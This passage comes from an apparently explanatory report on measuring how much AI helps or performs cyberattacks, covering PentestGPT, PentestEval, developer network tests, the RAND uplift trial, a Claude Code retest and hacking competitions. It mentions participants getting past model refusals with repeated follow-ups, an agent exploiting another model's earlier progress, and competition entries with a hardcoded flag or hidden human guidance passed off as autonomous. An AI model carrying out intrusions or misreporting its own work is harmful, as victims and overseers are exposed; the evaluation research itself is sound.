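Testers can supply the missing work in three ways. A person can carry out what the AI decides, which tests the AI's judgement without requiring it to perform the actions itself. An expert's recorded answer can replace the AI's output for a phase, which shows how much that phase was holding the AI back. Testers can also start the AI from a prepared position, such as a working account on an office computer, and see how far it gets.

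These methods give different numbers for the same AI. In the test on the pump maker's network, having a person do the lateral movement brought the success rate to 68 per cent. A recorded answer is always right, so it would bring the rate to 0.9 × 1 × 0.95, or 86 per cent, which is higher than the AI would achieve with a partner who sometimes fails. If the AI started after lateral movement, it would succeed 95 per cent of the time, but the test would measure only data extraction.

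### People who carry out a model's instructions

The chat models of 2023 needed a person to run their commands. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard on 13 practice targets, divided into 182 sub-tasks. The model received a description of the target and proposed a step, then a certified penetration tester carried it out and typed back the result. The testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they saw an obvious mistake. The model therefore ran none of the commands but made nearly all of the decisions.

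The figure was a little below 100 per cent because the rules had exceptions. The testers used their own expertise to operate programs with graphical interfaces, described images in words, and corrected commands that the model had written for a different version of a tool. Each of these removed an obstacle that an unattended agent would have faced.

GPT-4 completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks, or 52 per cent, and finished five of the 13 targets: four of the seven easy ones, one of the four medium ones and neither of the two hard ones. On the hard targets it completed 10 of 34 sub-tasks. Bard finished two targets and GPT-3.5 one. If GPT-4 had an independent 52 per cent chance of completing each sub-task, it would finish a target with the average 14 sub-tasks about once in 9,000 tries, so its successes were concentrated on certain targets.

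Deng and colleagues sorted the reasons for failure across 195 trials. The most common was that the model lost track of earlier results (74 cases), followed by wrong commands (55). They built PentestGPT to deal with the first problem. It has three modules, each with its own session of the language model. One keeps a tree of finished and remaining tasks and picks the next, another turns that task into commands, and the third summarises the commands' output. PentestGPT completed 59 per cent more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. It also solved four of ten current challenges on HackTheBox, a training platform, for about $130 in OpenAI fees.

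With PentestGPT, a person still carried out every step and could edit the task tree if they disagreed with it. Mayoral-Vilches, one of the tool's makers, later put it at level 2 of his scale for similar reasons. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) notes that some human intelligence contributes to PentestGPT's success and that nobody yet knew how much. Measuring that contribution required running the same tool without the person.

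### PentestEval

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this as part of a larger benchmark of 346 tasks in 12 scenarios. Each scenario is a vulnerable web application modelled on incidents from the past decade, and one contains a flaw that nobody had published. Two certified penetration testers built the scenarios. Three other experts then independently attacked each one until they succeeded. All five reviewed and retested the solutions and settled disagreements by vote. The three experts' first answers agreed closely, with scores above 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

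The benchmark divides an attack into six stages, which are narrower than the six phases of the pump case. The researchers didn't test the models on the first stage, information collection, because they ran a fixed set of ordinary tools for it and gave every model the same profile of the target. For each of the other five, they gave the model the experts' output from the previous stage and compared its answer with the experts' answer. The last two stages involve exploits, which are code or commands that take advantage of a weakness.

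| Stage | What it has to produce | What the score measures | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information collection | A profile of the target | Not tested | None |
| Weakness gathering | A list of possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Weakness filtering | The weaknesses that apply to this target | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | A ranking of what to try next | Agreement with the experts' ranking | 0.25 |
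| Exploit generation | An exploit that works | Share that had the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | A repaired exploit | Share that ran after repair | 0.60 |

The models did worst at choosing what to try next. They tended to judge each weakness separately and miss that some had to be exploited before others, as when an attacker needs an administrator's account to reach the function they want to abuse. Sorting the weaknesses by their published severity ratings, without AI, scored 0.245, almost the same as the average model. In exploit generation, 69 per cent of the exploits ran without syntax errors but only 26 per cent did what they were supposed to do. The higher score for revision means less than it seems to, because it measures only whether a broken exploit runs after the repair, not whether it achieves anything.

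These scores measure agreement with experts, not the probability of success, so they can't be multiplied as in the three-phase example. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.39, 0.65, 0.27 and 0.27 on the four stages from gathering to exploit generation, and the product is less than 2 per cent. When Yang and colleagues connected those stages into a pipeline that used GPT-4o throughout, it completed the attack in 31 per cent of runs. A list of weaknesses that only partly overlaps with the experts' may still contain the one the attack needs. The pipeline also tried an exploit for every weakness it had selected and could revise each exploit up to five times. A low score at a stage is evidence that the model's answers differ from the experts', but it is weaker evidence that the attack would fail there.

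### With and without the expert

For the end-to-end tests, Yang and colleagues ran each system three times on each of the 12 scenarios, so each rate comes from 36 runs. All the systems used GPT-4o except Nuclei, an ordinary scanner that works through prepared templates.

| System | Successful runs of 36 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent, an autonomous agent | 1 | 3% |
| VulnBot, a team of autonomous agents | 2 | 6% |
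| Nuclei | 4 | 11% |
| PentestGPT, with software carrying out its suggestions | 11 | 31% |
| Pipeline of fixed stages | 11 | 31% |
| PentestGPT, with a security expert carrying out its suggestions | 14 | 39% |

The two PentestGPT rows differ only in who carried out the suggestions, so comparing them comes closest to measuring the person's contribution. The expert's advantage was three runs out of 36, which could easily be due to chance, so the results are compatible with the person adding nothing or a good deal. The experts may also have contributed more than typing, since they chose when to end the session.

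PentestAgent, VulnBot and the version of PentestGPT with software in place of the expert all ran without a person on the same model, but PentestGPT succeeded about five times as often as the better of the other two, so the absence of a person doesn't by itself explain their low rates. How the scaffolding organised the work made a bigger difference than whether an expert was present. Yang and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found that the agents often went straight from a general plan to trying attacks, without first working out what they had learned about the target. In one scenario, every system received the same fragment of the application's code, which revealed a hidden function that an attacker could use. The pipeline found the function at once because gathering weaknesses was a separate step. PentestGPT found it after several other attempts had failed, and PentestAgent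 never did.

The systems also worked under different limits. VulnBot's three roles had five interactions each, and PentestAgent's attacking agent could issue at most 100 commands, while PentestGPT had no fixed limit. The researchers kept each system's original settings. This is fair to the designers, but some of the difference between the systems may come from agents running out of turns.

### Replacing the output of a stage

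Yang and colleagues then replaced the output of some stages in the pipeline with experts' answers. Supplying the experts' list of weaknesses raised the success rate from 31 to 50 per cent. Adding their filtered list raised it to 53 per cent, and adding their attack decisions raised it to 67 per cent. The researchers did not supply correct exploits, because that would have meant handing over a successful attack.

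The replacements were cumulative, so only the list of weaknesses was replaced on its own. This matters less in a strict pipeline, where each stage receives only the output of the stage before it. A correct filtered list makes the model's own gathering irrelevant, and correct decisions make both earlier stages irrelevant. The 67 per cent is therefore roughly the success rate of generating and revising exploits when the earlier stages' output is correct.

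Dividing each success rate by the next gives an estimate of how much GPT-4o's work on each stage lowers the rate. Having GPT-4o gather the weaknesses multiplies the rate by 31 ÷ 50, or about 0.6. Having it do the filtering multiplies the rate by about 0.95, and having it make the decisions, by about 0.8. The exploits account for the remaining factor of 0.67. By this estimate, gathering weaknesses and writing exploits lowered the rate most and decisions came third, although GPT-4o scored far lower on decisions than on gathering. Yang and colleagues call decision-making a major bottleneck. The increase of 14 percentage points from the experts' decisions supports that, but the experts' list of weaknesses produced an increase of 19.

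The samples are too small for fine distinctions, since the step from 50 to 53 per cent is one run out of 36. The paper's counts of fully and partly solved scenarios imply slightly higher rates for the three versions with expert answers, at least 56, 58 and 72 per cent, but the order of the results is the same. The results come from one fixed pipeline and one model, and a system that can go back and check its work might recover from a bad list.

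In a separate test of decision-making, the researchers gave the models the correct aim of each step, such as logging in as an administrator, but not the answer. The average score rose from 0.25 to 0.50, whereas asking the models to reason step by step raised it only to 0.31. A person who knew the general course of an attack but none of the technical details could have supplied those aims, yet a count of commands would put that person's share of the work at zero.

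The benchmark covers a narrow part of an intrusion. Its scenarios mostly end when the attacker controls a web server, so they include no lateral movement and little data extraction. With the fixed tools, the models also don't have to do reconnaissance. In the pump case, the results would apply to little beyond initial access.

The nine models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the GPT-4o version in the end-to-end tests is from August 2024. Newer agents are much stronger, at least on single tasks. OpenAI reported that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and UK AISI got a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level challenges. The rates of 3 and 6 per cent are therefore not a guide to what autonomous agents can do in 2026. An expert's pointers may still help newer agents,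 though. In the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, more concrete hints about the weaknesses doubled the best system's success on web tasks.

### Plans and partial solutions from the developer

AI companies use a related design when they decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's system card for its models o3 and o4-mini (2025) describes two simulated networks. The larger imitates a small online retailer with sensitive information in its cloud storage, and the smaller has only two machines. In both, the model started with a foothold on one machine, so the test left out initial access. OpenAI ran each network in three versions. In one, the model received only the goal and login credentials for the first machine. In another, it also received a rough plan, and in the last, partial solution code.

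No model solved either network in any of twelve attempts with the goal alone or with the plan. With the partial code, o3 and o4-mini solved both networks in a fairly high share of single attempts. OpenAI also tracked intermediate milestones. In the retailer's network, the plan took both models considerably further, but they got stuck when they had to run their own code on the web server. The models needed more than a plan in these networks, whereas in the PentestEval pipeline the experts' list of weaknesses alone added 19 percentage points.

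The system card does not specify how much of the solution the code contained, so it is hard to judge how worrying the success with partial code is. An attacker could get similar code from a more skilled accomplice. The older models in the test sometimes failed even with the code because they did not read it properly, so the handover lost information although the file was complete.

In the same system card, o3 did much better on single tasks than on linked ones. Given twelve attempts at each, it solved 59 per cent of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but it never reached the end of either network without the code. OpenAI concluded that o3 and o4-mini did not reach "High" in cybersecurity, a level that brings extra safeguards, and began building harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models of a newer family as High. That classification applies to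 a whole model, so it does not show which phases the newer models can do without help.

### What a run of failures proves

Tests that start an agent from a prepared position often end with no successes. OpenAI ran each version of the retailer network 30 times, and 30 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 10 per cent per attempt. Nothing in the system card suggests that the true rate was that high, but an attacker with a 10 per cent chance at each of twenty similar shops would succeed against at least one of them 88 per cent of the time.

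Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record without successes a clean sheet, and work out what can be concluded from it about a campaign of many attempts. The answer depends on what happens to the attackers after a failure. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of success at each of two steps, and the attackers can make at most 20 attempts. If every failure gets them thrown out of the network, they need two successes in a row, and their chance is about 0.2 per cent. If they keep their foothold after a failure, they need only two successes in total, and their chance is about 1.7 per cent, nine times as high.

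The same effect makes it hard to interpret a test in which the agent never succeeds. In the paper's example, testers try an agent ten times at each of four milestones and it fails every time. They want to be 97.5 per cent confident that a campaign has at most a 1 per cent chance of success. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the 40 failures justify that claim for campaigns of up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they justify it only for up to ten attempts. The ten-attempt limit applies to victims with poor detection, because an intruder that nobody notices keeps its progress.

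The calculation also requires that the agent be at least as likely to succeed from a prepared position as from the same point in a real intrusion. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test cannot be used to check this. An agent that broke in by itself may know things about the network that the testers did not include in the prepared position, and it would then do better than it did in the test.

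### The cost of expert answers

Researchers' use of phase substitution is limited by the work of writing the correct output for every phase. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) found that only four of 19 benchmarks give credit for single stages or milestones. These benchmarks reveal bottlenecks that a pass-or-fail result hides, but they take far more expert work to prepare and make systems harder to compare, because each benchmark divides the attack differently. According to *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis* (2025), one of the four, AutoPenBench, also compares autonomous agents with semi-autonomous ones on 33 tasks.

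The method also works only on targets that an expert has already broken into. Real intruders sometimes look for weaknesses that nobody knows about, and for these no expert's answer exists. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, describes a newer test called FrontierCyber, in which models attack current commercial systems with their normal defences, no planted flaws and no prescribed route. Testers can still give the model a better starting position or have a person carry out its commands, but they cannot supply the correct answer for a phase until a person or a model has found one. Even then, the answer may leave out other possible routes.

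## Randomised trials of people with AI help, and the same tasks given to agents

Phase substitution shows how much an AI gains from a skilled partner. Uplift trials measure the reverse, which is how much people gain from an AI. Researchers divide volunteers at random into a group that may use AI and a control group that may not, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

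The measured effect of AI help can be negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### What random assignment adds

Police records of attempted break-ins could show a higher success rate for hackers who used AI even if AI made no difference. Suppose skilled hackers succeed half the time and novices a tenth of the time, and that four in five AI users are skilled but only one in five of the others are. AI users would then succeed 42 per cent of the time and the others 18 per cent. The records could also make AI look useless or even harmful when it helps, if novices turn to it because they can't manage without it.

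When a coin toss decides who gets AI, a person's skill doesn't affect which group they join. In the example, both groups would contain about the same mix of people and succeed at about the same rate, so the trial would correctly find no uplift. In a small trial, one group can still get more of the skilled people by chance. Researchers allow for this with a margin of error, and they can reduce the imbalance by sorting volunteers by skill and tossing the coin within each skill level.

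### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish.

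RAND reported results separately for novices and for more technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, reports that the participants had eight hours to work on the challenges and used the models as chatbots. They therefore had to run the commands themselves.

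The trial found little evidence that AI helps people complete a whole attack. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, and the difference for technical participants was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance. Aguirre and colleagues see the larger gain for novices as a possible sign of "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps the least skilled people most, but they call the evidence limited.

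A small trial can give a statistically insignificant result even when the true effect is large. Suppose 19 of 40 novices with AI finished an attack chain, compared with 12 of 40 without it. The difference is 17.5 points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is about 21 points, so the true effect could be anything from slight harm to a gain of 38 points. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 48 per cent, and about 1,400 in each for the same chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, researchers should state what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the statistical power to show.

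The harder chains raise another problem, because a trial can hardly measure a difference between two rates that are both close to zero. If one person in 78 finished without AI and three in 78 finished with it, the success rate would have tripled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A biology trial of similar size had the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of novices with AI completed a series of laboratory tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. With 153 participants, that is about four people against five.

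Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. These figures also cover only people who finished, so random assignment no longer fully ensures that the groups compared are similar. Suppose three of ten novices finish without AI, in an average of five hours. With AI, those three would take two hours each, and two weaker novices would also finish, in six and seven hours. The average with AI would be 3.8 hours, so AI would appear to make people 1.3 times faster, although it made the original three 2.5 times faster.

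Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused by the model, and 40 per cent of those, about a fifth of everyone with AI, lost time because they needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, and a model that never refused might have helped more. It is hard to say how much more, because the participants who were refused may have asked riskier questions, perhaps having got further, so comparing them with the others would be unfair.

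### Early gains and the phases people hand over

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices basic skills, motivation to continue, or both, rather than simply improving their work on every task.

AI help on the first question alone can greatly increase the share of novices who finish a chain. Suppose a chain has four questions, half of the novices pass the first without AI, and 80 per cent of those who reach each later question pass it. Then 0.5 × 0.8³, or about 26 per cent, finish the chain. If AI raises the pass rate on the first question to 85 per cent and changes nothing else, 44 per cent finish. That uplift of 18 points is as large as the one for novices on the easiest chain.

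If the same pattern holds in real intrusions, novices would rely on a chatbot mainly at the start, to understand what they are looking at, choose a tool and get a first result. Its help would be less effective after that, and many would fail. In the pump case, this suggests that a chatbot would help with reconnaissance and perhaps initial access, while lateral movement would still depend on the group's specialist. But the first question of a chain is not the same as reconnaissance, and a novice who gets good advice still carries out the phase himself.

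Results for the later questions are also hard to interpret, because AI changes who reaches them. Suppose there are 100 novices in each group. Without AI, 50 reach the second question and 40 of them pass, a rate of 80 per cent. With AI, 85 reach it. The 50 who would have reached it anyway now pass at a rate of 90 per cent, and the other 35 pass at 60 per cent. The overall rate is 78 per cent, so AI seems to make little difference on the second question, even though it raised the pass rate of the first 50 and enabled the other 35 to reach the question.

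Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Over the year, AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6 per cent, while the use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9 per cent. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium or high risk grew from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, mainly among people who used AI for activities such as lateral movement. Anthropic concludes that people no longer need to be among the most technically sophisticated to operate across all the stages of an attack.

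These records have no control group, and they include only accounts that the company caught and could study in detail. They are better evidence of what people ask AI to do than of whether the AI succeeds. Still, they suggest that the trial's picture of AI as a help with the first steps was already becoming outdated for some attackers.

### The same challenges given to an agent

Sperisen and colleagues then gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including the chains that nearly all the participants had failed to finish in eight hours, and the fees totalled less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to work around hung processes.

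Measured by share of commands, the agent's autonomy in this test must have been close to 100 per cent. The human interventions are harder to classify. Working around a hung process was a rescue if the hang would otherwise have ended the attempt, but it takes no hacking skill, and a timer that stops frozen programs could probably replace the person.

In one case, a model found and used another model's earlier progress on the same target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an agent might similarly exploit a real victim's system that had been only partly repaired after an earlier break-in. Reusing progress also makes test results misleading, because the second model's time and cost are lower than if it had started from the beginning. Testers can avoid this by restoring the target to its original state before each attempt.

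Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to attacks that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. They add that AI may also be strengthening defenders, who were not part of the challenges, and that tests without active defenders may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

### What changed between the two studies

The retest used newer models than the trial and ran them as agents, so software rather than a novice carried out the commands. The researchers who had run the trial, rather than recruits, were in charge.

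Researchers would need four conditions to separate the effect of newer models from the effect of using them as agents. RAND observed two of them, shown in the first and last columns of the table below. The percentages are invented to illustrate three explanations that would fit what RAND saw on a hard chain.

| Explanation | 2025 model, novice with chatbot | 2025 model as agent | 2026 model, novice with chatbot | 2026 model as agent |
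|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over execution was enough | 2% | 85% | 5% | 95% |
| Better models were enough | 2% | 5% | 85% | 95% |
| Both were necessary | 2% | 5% | 10% | 95% |

The explanations have different consequences for policy. If handing over execution was enough, older models would already be dangerous in the right scaffolding, and restricting the newest ones would achieve little. If better models were enough, an ordinary chatbot would now need the same safeguards as an agent. If both were necessary, developers could concentrate on the agents with the strongest models.

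Evidence from other tests makes the first explanation less likely. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the RAND trial, ran as an agent in two of the company's simulated networks and never reached the end of either without partial solution code. But those were different tasks, and GPT-5 was a stronger model. In PentestEval, results were not clearly better when an expert, rather than software, carried out the model's suggestions. Novices make more mistakes than experts, though, so the step from chatbot to agent probably matters a good deal for them. The third explanation seems the most likely, but RAND's two studies cannot confirm it.

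The cheapest way to learn more would be to run the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges. This would need no participants and would probably cost little, as long as the developers still offered those models. Testing novices with newer models as chatbots would require a new trial, but old transcripts could provide part of the answer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reviewed the conversations from the 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A similar analysis of RAND's transcripts could show whether newer models would have answered the participants' questions correctly, but not whether novices would have followed the answers.

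RAND's claim about beginners also needs more evidence. The prompts were plain enough that a beginner could plausibly have got the same results, but the researchers knew the challenges, and nobody randomly assigned beginners to use Claude Code. A beginner might give up during installation, accept a false report of success or fail to notice a hung process.

### Known weaknesses of uplift trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND team's interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000, so the RAND hacking trial was larger than most.

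The control group in a trial can often get AI elsewhere, whereas patients in a drug trial probably can't obtain the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that search engines now include AI answers. If a fifth of the control group secretly use AI and benefit as much as the group given it, a true uplift of 20 points will be measured as 16. Trials that last a few hours in one place are easier to police than trials that run for weeks. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring, restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, in which people can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data.

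The AI itself may change during a study. A researcher on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that one model began refusing far more requests while the team was still designing the experiment. If a change reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups remains sound, but the trial measures the average effect of a changing product. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the results mix two treatments. RAND's trial ran for about five months, long enough for such changes. The interviewees' main remedy is for developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version.

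Participants also know whether they have AI. Some may try harder because they expect it to work, and others may trust it too much. Medical researchers usually try to remove such effects with a placebo, but here they may belong in the measurement. If a chatbot's encouragement keeps a beginner working for six hours, that encouragement is also part of the help AI gives a real attacker. It is a problem only if the trial is meant to measure how much the model knows. Part of RAND's onboarding uplift may come from such effects, since Aguirre and colleagues mention motivation as well as skills.

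Volunteers may also differ from the attackers they are meant to represent. Researchers cannot recruit criminals, so they use students and professionals, who have different motives and nothing to lose if they fail. An intruder may also have weeks for a task that took one day in a trial. One interviewee from an AI company said that a person who had never used generative AI might gain little from it at first but succeed with it after six months of practice. Another interviewee distinguishes how well people can use AI for a task today from how well they could use a released model after a few years of practice. Trials measure the first, but the second matters more in deciding whether to release a model.

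The challenges cover only some of the routes an attacker could take. One interviewee, a cybersecurity researcher, worried that uplift in unrealistic test environments would not matter. Another pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on others. RAND tested three chains, and a model might help more with work that none of them contained, such as sorting through thousands of stolen files.

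Trials are also slow to run and hard to repeat. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model the day after its release, but to repeat a trial they have to recruit new people. RAND's participants finished in January 2026 and the results appeared on 28 May. According to the follow-up, publicly available agents could already solve the challenges by then. The retest came out four weeks later. The trial is therefore more useful as a record of what chatbots added in late 2025 than as a guide to the present risk.

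### Varying the phase in which people get help

No published hacking trial seems to have varied the phase in which participants receive AI help. The closest studies have no randomised comparison. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used the agent system CAI to try to match results from a national competition. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave all 41 participants an AI assistant, and autonomous agents attempted the same challenges separately.

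A trial could borrow the method of phase substitution. Researchers could recruit 160 novices and test them on reconnaissance, lateral movement and data extraction on a copy of the pump manufacturer's network, tossing a coin for each novice and each phase to decide whether the person may use AI. Each of the eight resulting combinations would have only about 20 people, but to estimate the effect of AI help with lateral movement, researchers would compare all of the roughly 80 people who had it with the roughly 80 who did not. If 48 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second succeeded at that phase, the difference of 18 points would be statistically significant, since the margin of error would be about 15 points.

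Everyone would start each phase from an expert's correct output. One flaw in this design is that novices who learn from the AI in one phase may use that knowledge in the next, when they are supposed to be working alone. Researchers could vary the order of the phases to estimate this effect, though this would make the exercise somewhat less realistic. They could also have another group of novices use an agent in every phase, which would test directly whether beginners can do what RAND's researchers did with Claude Code.

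## Hacking competitions that compare assisted teams with autonomous agents

In hacking competitions, people with AI help, people without it and agents running alone attempt the same challenges. Entrants decide how to use AI, so a difference between groups may come from the people in them. RAND prevented this by assigning people at random. But competitions attract skilled players as well as novices, the challenges are often new, and some organisers require records of who did what. Most of these events use the "jeopardy" format, in which teams pick from a list of separate challenges and earn points for each flag.

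### Proof of who did the work

In *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe how they ran a contest for teams that use language models at CSAW, a student-run security event. In the main track of 2025, teams had ten days for 16 challenges and chose one of three modes. In the human-in-the-loop mode, people discuss the problem with a model and usually run the tools themselves. In the autonomous mode, an agent chooses and carries out every step, and people may only start, stop or watch it. This mode is level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. In the hybrid mode, people and an agent share the work and must mark each point where the work passes between them.

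To get credit for a correct flag, human-in-the-loop teams also had to submit their complete conversations with the model, and autonomous teams had to submit their code and an unaltered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Hybrid teams had to submit both. The judges then checked that the flag followed from the recorded steps.

The judges rejected eight submissions in 2024 and 2025. One transcript showed sensible work on a cryptography problem, but the last step printed a flag that somebody had already written into the program, so the judges could not tell where the flag came from. In a supposedly autonomous entry, a person had told the agent which weaknesses to look for and how to use them. The agent still ran the commands, so its share of commands would have been close to 100 per cent, and the person's help was visible only in the full log.

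The organisers scored solved challenges by weight:

solve score = 100 × total weight of the challenges solved ÷ total weight of all challenges

In 2025 the solve score made up only 30 per cent of a team's result, while creativity counted for 50 per cent and the presentation for 20. Autonomous or customised systems could earn up to 25 per cent in bonus credit if they came with detailed records, even if they solved nothing. A team that solved a quarter of the challenges by weight gained 7.5 points out of 100 from its solve score, so it could benefit from entering an ambitious agent that hacked badly. The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to hacking ability, and Xi and colleagues compare the modes by the number of challenges solved.

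### Results by mode

| Type of challenge | Human in the loop (17 teams) | Autonomous (2 teams) | Hybrid (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (4 challenges) | 38% | 63% | 75% |
| Web applications (3) | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Reverse engineering (3) | 12% | 0% | 44% |
| Attacks on compiled programs (5) | 5% | 20% | 27% |
| Miscellaneous (1) | 18% | 50% | 100% |

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. On average, human-in-the-loop teams solved 2.7 of the 16 challenges, autonomous teams 5.5 and hybrid teams 7.7. (The percentages in the table come from the paper's counts for each challenge, which don't quite match its summary figures. They imply an average of 3.2 for the human-in-the-loop teams, and the paper gives hybrid teams 60 per cent in cryptography.)

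Xi and colleagues think automation has the greatest advantage when a solver has to try things repeatedly and use many tools. That is plausible, but there were only two autonomous teams, so one team solving the miscellaneous challenge raised their solve rate on it from 0 to 50 per cent.

The figures also leave out teams that solved nothing. Of the 75 teams that registered, 38 took part and 22 made a valid submission, which required at least one solved challenge. If four of the 16 teams without a valid submission had used autonomous agents, the average for autonomous teams would fall from 5.5 to 1.8, below that of the human-in-the-loop teams. Xi and colleagues add that teams with more experience and engineering skill probably chose more autonomy, and they warn against treating the higher solve rates as an effect of autonomy alone.

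Teams labeled "human in the loop" also differ widely in how much work the people do. An AI model sorted 48 of these teams' conversations by who led, and two people who checked 15 of them agreed with it on 12. In 29 of the 48, the team's AI found the weakness and planned the solution, while the person mostly asked for the next step or the whole answer. These conversations averaged fewer than two exchanges, compared with about ten for the seven in which the person and the AI reasoned together.

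### What contestants handed over

Researchers at William & Mary, an American university, and IBM recorded this kind of delegation during a live contest. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, they held a 24-hour event on campus with 17 previously unpublished challenges. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study. They could use an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude models, and 38 people sent it a total of 2,299 messages.

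Before the contest, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, and 61 per cent expected to refine solutions with it. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". This kind of delegation had a prevalence of 38 per cent in the logs. Refining solutions together, asking the AI to confirm an idea and rejecting its suggestions averaged 16 per cent. The researchers report that teams handed over larger tasks as the contest went on, which they attribute to time pressure.

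Most participants had also said they would want to understand a command before running it. During the contest, they took a median of 23 seconds to reply to the AI with the result of a suggested command, and they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the suggested commands. Someone working this way types the commands while the AI makes the decisions, the reverse of the pump thieves' second job. Measuring the AI's contribution by the share of commands it typed would make such a contestant look almost independent of it.

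The researchers concluded that contestants' prompts often limited the AI more than its reasoning did. People who had solved many security problems with AI before succeeded in 62 per cent of their tasks, compared with 27 per cent for people with little such experience. Stronger players described what they had noticed and passed on error messages, while novices gave too little context and then spent a long time on a wrong idea. Some of the weakest repeatedly resubmitted the whole challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked 13 per cent of the time. These percentages are rough because participants rated their own expertise and one person classified all the logs. People with more AI experience may also have been more skilled in other ways.

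### Autonomous agents on the same challenges

The researchers also ran four agents on the 17 challenges, each with three of the Claude models that participants could use. An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a higher spending limit each time. The strongest combination, a commercial agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost about $95. Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, which would have placed it third.

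This is good evidence that the best agents could outperform most of these teams, but the choice of agent and model mattered a great deal. With the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, the commercial agent scored 1,100 points and another agent scored 300. The two best agents could install tools as needed, while the other two had more restricted tools. The human teams' chat assistant gave them less tool support than the best agents got from their scaffolding, so bad prompts can't explain all of the agents' lead.

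In *STRIATUM-CTF*, Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026) report that their agent won a live contest at Florida State University against more than 30 teams. It beat the runner-up by only ten points, and they describe this single event as a demonstration of feasibility, not of superiority over human experts.

### Hack The Box's contests

Hack The Box, which runs the training platform where PentestGPT solved some challenges, also hosts much larger events. It publishes its own analysis of them and sells the kind of training its reports recommend. For NeuroGrid, a three-day event in November 2025, it gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams with AI agents. According to its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 441 of the 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge solved at least one (46 per cent), as did 87 of the 120 AI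 teams (73 per cent).

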